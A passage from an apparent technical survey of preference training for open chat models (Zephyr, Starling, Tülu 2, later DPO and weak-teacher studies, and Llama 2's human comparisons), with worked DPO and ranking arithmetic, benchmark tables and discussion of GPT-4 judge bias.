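Lee, Kim and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about large gaps. They kept UltraFeedback's four answers to each prompt and sorted the prompts into thirds, according to whether the answers varied widely in quality, were consistently good, or were consistently poor. They measured quality by how closely an answer resembled one from GPT-4o. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with DPO, the widely varying third gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 8.6%, compared with 13.5% for a random third and 17.7% for the consistently good third. With SimPO, the consistently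 good third gave 25.2%, compared with 17.5% for the full dataset.

The results may conflict because the two experiments changed different things. Melikidze and colleagues varied the answers to a fixed set of prompts, and their large-gap pairs nearly always had a strong winner. Lee, Kim and colleagues varied the prompts instead, without changing the answers. In UltraFeedback, a prompt with widely varying answers may well have a mediocre winner, or be a trivia question like the one about *Overboard*, which does little to teach a chat model how to write. Both results fit the view that the chosen answer has to be good. A wide gap between the chosen and rejected answers seems to help only when that condition is met. UltraFeedback's rule guarantees neither a good chosen answer nor a wide gap, because the best of four random answers can still be wrong.

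## Open chat models trained on AI preferences: Zephyr, Starling and Tülu 2

In October and November 2023, three groups released chat models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Hugging Face's Zephyr-7B and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset with DPO, and Berkeley's Starling-7B was trained on the Nectar dataset with a reward model and RL. On MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, all three came close to much larger or commercial models, and sometimes beat them. But GPT-4, which had labeled the training data, also graded both benchmarks. Zephyr and Starling did less well on tests with checkable answers and in votes by people, while the largest Tülu 2 model did fairly well.

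### Zephyr's recipe

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) set out to train a small chat model without any human labels. They started from the Mistral 7B base model and used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, for SFT. The first model they trained on it made capitalization errors and tended to begin responses with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization errors, which affected about 5% of the data, and filtered the dialogues down to about 200,000.

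For the preference stage, they took one pair of answers per UltraFeedback prompt. They drew the losing answer at random instead of always using the worst one, because they wanted more varied and difficult pairs. According to the paper, the winner was the answer with the highest mean of the four aspect scores, but the pairs were actually based on the faulty overall scores that Argilla found.

The final model was trained for one pass over the dialogues and three passes over the preference pairs. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors.

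### One DPO update in numbers

DPO computes the reward for an answer from the policy itself. With the SFT model as the frozen copy, the reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ plus the $Z(x)$ term, which cancels when the two answers in a pair are compared. In the Zephyr paper, Tunstall and colleagues leave out the logarithm, evidently by mistake, because the loss they give next is correct and matches the one Rafailov and colleagues derived.

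Zephyr used $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose the frozen copy gives the winning answer a log-probability of −254 and the losing one −257, which is about average for Zephyr's held-out pairs. Suppose also that one update moves these values to −253 and −261. The table leaves out the $Z(x)$ term:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's log-probability | −254 | −253 |
| Loser's log-probability | −257 | −261 |
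| Winner's reward | 0 | 0.1 |
| Loser's reward | 0 | −0.4 |
| Predicted chance that the winner is better | 50% | 62% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Weight of this pair in the next update | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The weight is the probability the model still assigns to the wrong answer. If the update had moved the rewards the other way, the pair's weight would have risen to 0.62.

Real updates are much smaller. In the training log on the model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the average held-out winner had gained 0.4 in log-probability after 100 updates, and the average loser had lost 1.9. By the end of training, both had become less likely, with the average winner down 45 and the average loser down 83. For an answer of 300 tokens, a loss of 45 makes each token about 14% less likely on average.

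DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers. The model can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the losing answer's likelihood falls faster. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody has labeled. DPO therefore does not necessarily teach a model to imitate the winning answers.

The log also shows severe overfitting. By the third pass, the loss on the training pairs was around 0.01. On held-out pairs it fell to 0.50 during the first pass, then rose to 0.75, which is worse than the 0.69 a model would get by assigning even odds to every pair. The model still ranked 78% of the held-out pairs correctly, so the higher loss came mainly from overconfidence on the pairs it got wrong. Tunstall and colleagues were surprised that the overfitting didn't hurt the model's chat scores, and three passes of DPO gave the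 best model.

### What Zephyr could do

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons and Llama 2 Chat won 92.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Zephyr was much weaker in math and coding. The Tülu 2 team published category scores in which GPT-4 gave Zephyr 9.4 for writing and 9.6 for the humanities, but 5.1 for coding and 4.5 for math. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 7.05 for both coding and math.

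GPT-4 still graded Zephyr higher in math than Llama 2 Chat 70B, which got 3.3. But on GSM8k, a set of school math problems with known answers, Llama 2 Chat solved 59% and Zephyr 28%. MT-Bench has only ten math questions, so both results could be right. They also fit the earlier evidence that GPT-4 often accepted wrong solutions.

One of the paper's examples, which Tunstall and colleagues say they picked to show the model's ability to follow math instructions, contains such an error. A startup invests \$8,000 in its first year and halves the amount each year after that. Zephyr correctly gives \$4,000 for the second year and \$2,000 for the third, but puts the three-year total at \$12,000 instead of \$14,000.

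To find out which stages mattered, they trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with a single pass of DPO where they used it:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO failed without SFT because the model never properly learned the format of a conversation. In one example, it answered a riddle correctly but then kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns.

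DPO after SFT gave Zephyr a large increase on MT-Bench, but its gain of 0.4 points on AlpacaEval is well within the margin of error. Tunstall and colleagues describe the increase as large on both benchmarks. Zephyr had most of its score before any preference training, which leaves open how much improving the SFT data alone could have raised it.

In the third row, SFT on the best answers lowered both scores, including a seven-point drop on AlpacaEval, though the researchers conclude that it makes no difference. Nearly the same answers helped when DPO contrasted them with worse ones. UltraFeedback's best answer is only the best of four, often from a mediocre model, so it makes a poor example to copy even when it works well as the preferred answer in a comparison.

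### Starling's reward model and RL step

Starling's developers kept the separate reward model that DPO removes. In *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe replacing Llama 2 7B Chat's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score.

They trained it on Nectar's rankings of seven answers. The usual formula for this, the Plackett–Luce model, extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all seven answers, then the best of the remaining six, and so on. If $r_1$ is the score of the top answer and $r_K$ that of the bottom one, the probability of the ranking is

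$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three answers, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The chance of choosing the first from all three is 66.5%, and the chance of then choosing the second over the third is 73.1%, so this ranking has a probability of 48.6%. Training adjusts the scores to make GPT-4's rankings more probable. It treats each ranking of seven answers as six linked choices rather than 21 unrelated pairs.

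The policy began as OpenChat 3.5, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. It generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called advantage-induced policy alignment (APA) updated the policy. APA estimates each token's advantage, meaning how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. The token's target log-probability is its log-probability under the starting model plus the advantage divided by a constant, and APA penalizes the policy's squared distance from that target. If the constant is 1, a token with an advantage of 0.5 should become about 65% more likely. Because the target includes the starting model's log-probability, it also keeps the policy from drifting too far from that model.

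Zhu and colleagues report that RL raised the MT-Bench score from 7.81 to 8.09 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 88.5% to 92.0%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.3 to 63.9. The Decoder reports that performance in math and coding stayed the same or got slightly worse, and that the researchers credit the method with improving helpfulness and safety. The evidence that it improved safety is thin, because neither chat benchmark tests safety and Starling remained vulnerable to jailbreaks.

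Starling's developers wrote that it beat every model on MT-Bench except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Their table lists GPT-3.5 Turbo at 7.94, the score of its March 2023 version. The Tülu 2 team measured 8.39 for the June version, which would put that version ahead of Starling.

A later reward model, *Starling-RM-34B*, applies the same training on Nectar to the larger Yi-34B-Chat.

### DPO at 70 billion parameters

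Tunstall and colleagues had left open whether their recipe would work on much larger models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, using Llama 2 at three sizes. They first fine-tuned each model on 326,154 examples, some written by people and many by OpenAI's models, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings. The 70-billion-parameter model was the largest DPO-trained model publicly released at the time. Its training took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips.

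The table shows each score before and after DPO:

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| School math (GSM8k) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| Questions in many languages (TydiQA) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
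| Toxic answers (ToxiGen) | 7.0 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Average length in characters | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

Training was stable at every size, and AlpacaEval scores rose by 8 to 11 points. Scores on knowledge and math barely changed. The worst side effect was in languages other than English, where the 70B model's score fell by a third. Ivison and colleagues note that the data for both stages was mostly English, and suggest adding other languages.

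The MT-Bench gains were uneven too. GPT-4's grades for writing and roleplay rose at all three model sizes, while its grades for math and coding fell. At 13 billion parameters, writing rose from 7.3 to 8.7 and math fell from 3.8 to 3.0. Each category has only 20 graded answers, so any single change could be noise, but noise is less likely to explain declines in both math and coding at every size.

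### When the labeler is also the grader

A model trained on GPT-4's preferences can score higher on a GPT-4-graded benchmark because its answers are better, or only because they are closer to what GPT-4 prefers. Suppose GPT-4 picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Training on its labels will make the model's answers longer, and GPT-4 will then give the model extra wins on the benchmark even though its answers are no better. A human grader might have noticed the problem, or at least rewarded the extra length less reliably.

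Tunstall and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, because GPT-4 was known to favor models distilled from it and wordy answers that may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues warn that their reward model has probably learned GPT-4's preference for longer answers and certain formats.

DPO made Tülu 2's answers between 15% and 40% longer. Zephyr's answers averaged 2,721 characters, about two and a half times the length of those from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The largest Tülu 2 beat that version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, 95.1% to 91.2%, but trailed it on MT-Bench (7.89 to 9.18) and in school math (71.5% to 95.0%). Few people would have called Tülu 2 the better model, so AlpacaEval was measuring something other than ability.

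AlpacaEval scores also depended on which version of GPT-4 graded the answers, and the benchmark didn't fix the version at the time. When Ivison and colleagues used the June version throughout, Zephyr got 86.3% instead of 90.6%, and Llama 2 Chat 70B got 94.5% instead of 92.7%. The gap between them grew from two points to eight.

Zephyr also outscored Llama 2 Chat 70B on TruthfulQA by 57 to 45, but UltraFeedback contains TruthfulQA's questions. Ivison and colleagues left that benchmark out of their comparisons for this reason.

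### What people preferred

The best check on GPT-4's grades is the voting on Chatbot Arena. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update gave ratings for all three models. A difference in ratings predicts how often one model beats another:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The table sets the votes beside the MT-Bench scores:

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena rating | Votes |
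|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June version) | 8.39 | 1112 | 15,974 |
| Tülu 2 with DPO, 70B | 7.89 | 1105 | 2,922 |
| Vicuna 33B | 7.12 | 1093 | 11,671 |
| Starling 7B | 8.09 | 1083 | 2,250 |
| OpenChat 3.5, 7B | 7.81 | 1077 | 4,662 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 6.86 | 1069 | 8,659 |
| Zephyr 7B | 7.34 | 1045 | 8,412 |

Voters preferred Llama 2 Chat 70B to Zephyr, reversing Zephyr's best-known result. Zephyr's rating is 24 points lower, so people would choose Llama's answer about 53% of the time. A gap that small is still remarkable for a model a tenth of the size. Voters also preferred Vicuna 33B, which had no preference training, to both Zephyr and Starling.

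Starling and OpenChat 3.5 are the only pair in the table that shows a model before and after training on AI preferences. Their ratings differ by six points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 51%. With 2,250 votes, Starling's rating has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so the votes don't show that RL improved the model, but they don't rule out a modest improvement.

Tülu 2 did best. Arena voters rated it about level with GPT-3.5 and 36 points above Llama 2 Chat 70B, which corresponds to winning 55% of the time. Tülu 2 and Llama 2 Chat started from the same Llama 2 base, and Meta had used more than a million human comparisons to train its chat model. This is good evidence that a laboratory using downloaded GPT-4 labels could match a large human-labeled effort, as judged by ordinary users. It doesn't show that the labels caused the result, because the two models also had different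 SFT data and LMSYS did not test Tülu 2 without DPO. Arena voters also tend to favor longer answers and certain styles.

### Safety

Constitutional AI had used AI feedback to make a model harmless. Tunstall and colleagues used it only to make Zephyr helpful, and state that they did not consider whether the model gives harmful or illegal advice. They call safety an important subject for later work but say it is harder to address, because suitable synthetic data is difficult to collect.

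The researchers also deliberately removed the datasets' "in-built alignment". Hugging Face reports that this raised Zephyr's MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but also more likely to produce problematic text. When the researchers asked for a scam text message, the model wrote one both after SFT and after DPO. The DPO version's message was about a free iPhone, and the model added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. The researchers suggest including harmful requests in the DPO data.

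Ivison and colleagues measured the result with ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups. Zephyr's answers were toxic 64% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the 7B Tülu 2 with DPO and 0% for Llama 2 Chat at every size. Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained on the same preference data, UltraFeedback, with the same DPO settings, so UltraFeedback can't be the main cause. Their base models differed, but the SFT data is a likelier explanation, since Tülu 2 was already down to 7% before DPO. UltraFeedback seems to have reinforced whatever safety a model had already learned, which was very little in Zephyr's case.

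### OpenAI's terms

Anyone who used GPT-4 to label data had agreed to limits on how they could use the labels. The 14 March version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) gives customers ownership of the output and lets them sell or publish it, but forbids them to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A general chat model could obviously count as such a model.

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which cover its API customers, contain the same ban with two exceptions. Customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and they may train models that classify or organize data if they don't distribute those models. The second exception might cover a private reward model, but it would not cover Starling's, because its developers published it. OpenAI's later *Services Agreement* keeps the ban "except for a Permitted Exception".

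The three groups licensed their models differently. Hugging Face released Zephyr under the MIT license, which allows commercial use. Zhu and colleagues list Starling under the permissive Apache 2.0 license on condition that nobody uses it to compete with OpenAI, but elsewhere on the same page they limit it to noncommercial use. The Allen Institute released Tülu 2 under its own license.

OpenAI's terms bind the people who use its services, but it is less clear that they bind someone who only downloads a finished dataset or model. That may be why a model trained on GPT-4's scores could carry a license as open as Zephyr's. A company that planned to sell a chatbot had to decide whether to risk the terms applying to it, pay for human labels, or find another AI judge.

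### Preference labels in later open recipes

Later open recipes kept AI preferences but gave them a smaller role. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute trained models of up to 405 billion parameters in three stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The DPO stage used an updated version of UltraFeedback's method, in which GPT-4o judged the answers, some of them written by the model being trained. RLVR replaces the judge with a program and rewards the model only when the program confirms that its answer is correct, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem. GPT-4's preferences had done little to improve the math of Zephyr, Starling and the first DPO-trained Tülu models, a shared weakness that RLVR addresses.

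By 2025, some developers had stopped using a judge to label their preference pairs too. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 both relied heavily on the DeltaQwen rule, under which a large Qwen model's answer is always labeled as better than a tiny one's. Using Qwen models, which have an open license, also avoids OpenAI's ban.

Developers still use judges when they want more varied pairs, as in the 2026 methods by Melikidze and colleagues that predict which two answers will differ most.

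## Experiments on whether the feedback or the stronger model brings the gain

Zephyr learned to chat by imitating GPT-3.5, then improved by training on GPT-4's preference labels. The second step introduced both preference training and a stronger model, so either could have produced the gain. Zephyr's developers didn't test training directly on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts. Sharma and colleagues, at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, ran that comparison in February 2024 and found that imitating GPT-4's answers worked as well as training on its feedback, or better.

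### GPT-4 as teacher and as judge

Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, the collection of shared ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna. The answers in ShareGPT come from GPT-3.5. They also had GPT-4 and the first version of Claude answer the prompts, then trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

For AI feedback, the researchers first trained each base model, the student, on a teacher model's answers to 10% of the prompts, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In a test with the 7-billion-parameter Llama, using the other 90% for SFT as well had helped little. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 compared the teacher's answer with the student's, and the student then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). The researchers found that pairs that included the teacher's answer produced better models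 than pairs of the student's own answers.

GPT-4 also graded the finished models on AlpacaEval's 805 questions, with the same instructions it had used for labeling. This should have favored the models trained on its labels.

| SFT on | Preference labels | Result on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's answers, all prompts | none | the baseline |
| GPT-3.5's answers, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% | over 10 points above the baseline for most base models |
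| GPT-4's answers, all prompts | none | as good as the row above, or better |
| GPT-4's answers, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% | little or no better than SFT on GPT-4's answers |

The results were much the same with Claude in GPT-4's place.

Llama 7B, the exception to the 10-point gain, improved much less from GPT-4's labels. It reached a win rate of 45.0%, compared with 71.1% for Mistral 7B. To find out whether Llama's own answers were too poor to learn from, Sharma and colleagues swapped the two models' preference data. Llama scored 47.6% with Mistral's data, and Mistral scored 68.5% with Llama's. These changes are small next to the 26-point gap between the models, so the benefit of feedback seems to depend more on the base model than on which model wrote the answers in the pairs. But if the pairs had the usual form, one answer in each came from GPT-3.5, so the swap changed only the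 other.

For Mistral 7B, DPO on GPT-4's labels added 14.4 points to the SFT score. PPO with a reward model added at most 3.4, which the researchers think may be because of their limited computing budget. They put the PPO result about 20 points below that of SFT on GPT-4's answers, so DPO would also trail the latter by up to 9 points.

The labels weren't necessarily cheaper than answers either, because a judge has to read two answers to produce one label. With a 100-token prompt, 300-token answers and 200 tokens of judging instructions, an answer costs about 2.1 cents and a label about 2.7 cents at the GPT-4 prices in Google's cost estimate. For people, comparing answers is cheaper than writing them, so Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback.

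### Why imitation can win

The paper explains the result with a bandit problem, a simplified task with no prompts and a fixed set of 100 possible answers, each with its own reward. The teacher's answers usually rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another learns a reward model from 500,000 correctly labeled pairs of its own answers, then shifts toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The second copy improves but remains well behind the first.

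The reason is visible in the formula from which DPO is derived. Because it only reweights the student's original probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, an answer that the student never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Here is an invented example with five answers, whose rewards run from 1 to 5, and $\beta = 1$:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
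| Student at the start | 30% | 50% | 19% | 1% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Student after feedback | 9% | 42% | 43% | 6% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Student after imitating the teacher | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 4.0 |

A smaller $\beta$ would move the second row further to the right, though never as far as the last answer. It would also increase the risk of reward hacking.

The argument assumes that the student can copy the teacher perfectly. That is easy with 100 fixed answers but much harder for a small language model. Gudibande and colleagues had shown that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but not its knowledge. If a real student falls well short of its teacher, the advantage of imitation shrinks.

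The bandit also differs from the main experiment, where every pair included an answer from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the student's preference data included good answers, but feedback still added almost nothing. A more likely explanation is that GPT-4's answer was nearly always the preferred one, so the student mostly learned from the labels to write like GPT-4, which it had already learned from SFT.

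### When the grader is related to the teacher

In these experiments, GPT-4 graded student models that had been trained on GPT-4's output. Li, Sun and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Preference Leakage* (2025) and found that judges often favor models trained on the judges' own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. The students started as base models, so they hadn't already learned to chat from another model's output. Each judge then compared the students' answers in pairs.

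If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right], \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

The quantity $A_{ij}$ is a student's average win rate from the two judges, so the score measures how far each judge rates its own student above that average. If both judges give their own student 60% of the wins, each average is 50% and the score is 20%. The table averages the scores from two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0:

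| Judges and their students | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both large scores involve Gemini, but the formula can't show which judge in a pair is biased. If GPT-4o split its votes evenly and Gemini gave 70% to its own student, the score would still be 21%. Gemini may be the only judge that favored its student, or GPT-4o and Llama may judge similarly to each other and differently from Gemini. The averages are consistent with either explanation, and only the second would give reason to suspect GPT-4o.

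The bias grew with the share of a student's training data that came from the related model, and in each family the smallest student tested showed the most bias. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features such as formatting. They also found that the bias was strongest on subjective questions. They count a generator and a judge as related if one was trained from the other or on its output, or if both belong to the same family, so the bias can extend beyond a judge's own students.

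This weakens the case for imitation, because a student trained entirely on GPT-4's answers may have gained extra wins from having GPT-4 as grader. The student trained on GPT-4's labels also had an advantage, because it had learned what GPT-4 prefers, and nobody knows which advantage was larger. Repeating the experiment with Claude doesn't resolve this, because Claude was also both teacher and grader. Human raters or tests with checkable answers could have settled the question, but Sharma and colleagues used only AlpacaEval. Their code's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, specify the original version of AlpacaEval, which lacks the later correction for answer length.

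### A judge much weaker than its student

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, as the judge for students 10 to 100 times its size. If AI feedback only passed on a stronger model's abilities, a judge this much weaker than its students would be useless.

The researchers split 100,000 of Anthropic's human-labeled pairs into two sets. They trained the judge with SFT and DPO on the first set, including its human labels. The judge then labeled the second set by scoring answers with the reward that DPO learns implicitly. They trained one copy of each student on the judge's labels and another on the human labels for the same pairs.

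A separate reward model scored students trained on the judge's labels at least as high as those trained on human labels. This held for OPT models from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and for Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma at about 7 billion. GPT-4 preferred each group about equally often, but it compared them on only 100 prompts per student, so the margin of error is about 10 points.

Larger judges with the same training, including Llama 3 8B, did not produce noticeably better students. GPT-4, which had only a prompt, did worse than OPT-125M in some cases. Tao and Li conclude that a judge's size matters little. But OPT-125M had learned from the same crowdworkers' labels, so it was extending their judgments to new pairs instead of supplying its own. The result is therefore more useful as evidence about extending a set of human labels than about replacing them.

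The judge's labels matched the human ones on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B on the matching and mismatching pairs separately:

| Pairs used, with the judge's labels | Reward score | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| Pairs where the judge agreed with people | 4.78 | 2.56 |
| Pairs where the judge disagreed with people | 4.01 | 1.79 |

Labels that always contradicted the human ones still produced more than two-thirds of the full gain. Tao and Li point out that the human labels were imperfect too. The reward model gave the judge's choice the higher score in 44.3% of the disagreements, though it scored the human choice higher more often.

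Much of the gain in the last row probably came from imitation. Each student went through SFT on the preferred answers before DPO, and the table measures gains over the base model, so they include the effect of both steps. Anthropic's assistants, which were probably much stronger than OPT-1.3B, had written those answers. The experiment thus removed the strong judge but still used a strong model's answers. Without a score after SFT alone, it can't show how much the feedback added.

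### Pairs of weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed the strong answers as well. They argue that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes.

The researchers first showed this by counting bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 per answer, and SFT on answers with three headings lowered that to 4.4. But when they used DPO to train the model to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. DPO had taught the model to prefer more headings, without any indication in the pairs of how many were enough.

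Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 recipe, in which GPT-4o's scores had cost about $10,000. They kept the recipe's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and 271,000 prompts but took both answers to each prompt from small models and always labeled the larger model's answer as better, which is the principle behind the DeltaQwen rule.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's score after DPO |
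|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3's own data, scored by GPT-4o | several stronger models | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks. The student improved even when the model that wrote the preferred answers scored 11 points lower than the student.

The "weak" models are weak on average but not at every skill. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on a benchmark of difficult math problems where the student scored 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 may include some ordinary distillation. With the best pairs, more than a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where the student rose from 12.2 to 36.1. The Llama pairs are a clearer test because both models scored below the student on the general knowledge test MMLU. They scored 62.9 and 46.1, and the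 student trained on their answers rose from 66.1 to 68.8.

Using GPT-4o as a judge did not raise the average score. When it relabeled the best set of pairs, it agreed with the rule of preferring the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and the model trained on its labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 under the rule. Most of the gain apparently came from the contrast between the two models' answers.

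Geng and colleagues also trained the student on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Widening the quality gap within a pair helped until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and widening it further made no difference. The student's score fell with two pairings, in which the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred to those of the 32-billion and 14-billion models. In both cases, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers fell during training, as they had with Zephyr. The researchers suggest that this does more damage when both answers are much better than the student's own, because DPO is then suppressing good behavior.

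They also prove that weak pairs can help in logistic regression, a simple classifier that answers yes or no depending on which side of a boundary a data point falls. A direction describes each classifier, and its accuracy depends on how closely that direction matches the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the match, with 1 as perfect, for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training on the preference pairs can improve the student if

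$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal. On the right, $e_0$ is the wrong part of the student's direction, and $e_\Delta$ is the difference between the teachers' wrong parts. The product $\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle$ is large when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's.

Suppose the student has a match of 0.8 and the teachers have matches of 0.3 and 0.1. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. If the errors point in random directions, the right side is typically about 0.007 with 10,000 dimensions, so the teachers almost always improve a good student. With 25 dimensions, the right side is typically about 0.13, so the teachers could easily make the student worse. Even with many dimensions, training has to stop before the student starts to copy the teachers' errors.

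Language models have many dimensions, but their errors aren't random. Models that learned from similar text, or from each other, tend to make the same mistakes, and the proof is not very reassuring when the student shares those mistakes.

### When feedback adds to imitation

If a stronger model is available and its owner permits training on its output, imitating it is the sensible first step. Anyone who reports a gain from AI feedback should also report the result of SFT on the judge's own answers. The developers of Zephyr, Starling and Tülu 2 did not make that comparison, so their results can't show that GPT-4's labels helped more than training on its answers would have.

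Preference training can still help a model that has already been trained to imitate good answers. Tülu 3's student had already had this training, yet DPO on preference pairs from a 3-billion-parameter model improved it more than further SFT on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. Sharma and colleagues found almost no gain from preference training after SFT on good answers. They used about 41,000 preference pairs and one benchmark, compared with 271,000 pairs and 11 benchmarks for Tülu 3, but no experiment has established whether either difference explains the disagreement.

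Feedback matters most to a developer with no stronger model to imitate. Anthropic had none when it developed constitutional AI, so the finding about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 doesn't count against that method. Lee and colleagues provided the most direct evidence that feedback works in this case when they improved a model using a labeler of the same size. Meta's self-rewarding models later went further by judging their own answers.

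Sharma and colleagues also left harmlessness out of their comparison with imitation, measuring only how well models followed instructions. They suggest that AI feedback may be a cheap way to teach safe behavior. Earlier results are mixed. People saw little difference in harmlessness between RLCD and SFT on RLCD's good replies, but DPO made the smallest Tülu 2 model much less toxic.

None of these experiments tested written principles. In the main comparison, GPT-4 was told only to choose the output that best matched the request, and Geng and colleagues' best recipe used no judge. If the contrast between paired answers matters more than the judge, principles may be more useful for writing the pairs, as in RLCD, than for labeling them.

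## Meta: human labels for Llama 2, then self-rewarding models

A developer that doesn't want to copy a stronger model can pay people to judge its model's answers or have the model judge them itself. Researchers at Meta tried both. In July 2023 the company released Llama 2 Chat, trained on more than a million human comparisons. In January 2024 a group from Meta and New York University published a method in which a model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base scores its own answers. Meta still used human preference labels for its next product, Llama 3.

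### Fourteen weeks of human comparisons

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last because Meta kept adding annotators and they became faster with practice. At the $0.67 per pair that Google's researchers estimated for summaries, the whole set would have cost about $950,000. The real cost was probably higher, since Meta's conversations averaged almost four turns.

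An annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two model variants and had to pick one. The annotator also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included being unsure). Meta used these ratings as margins in the reward model's loss, much as UltraRM's training later used GPT-4's scores.

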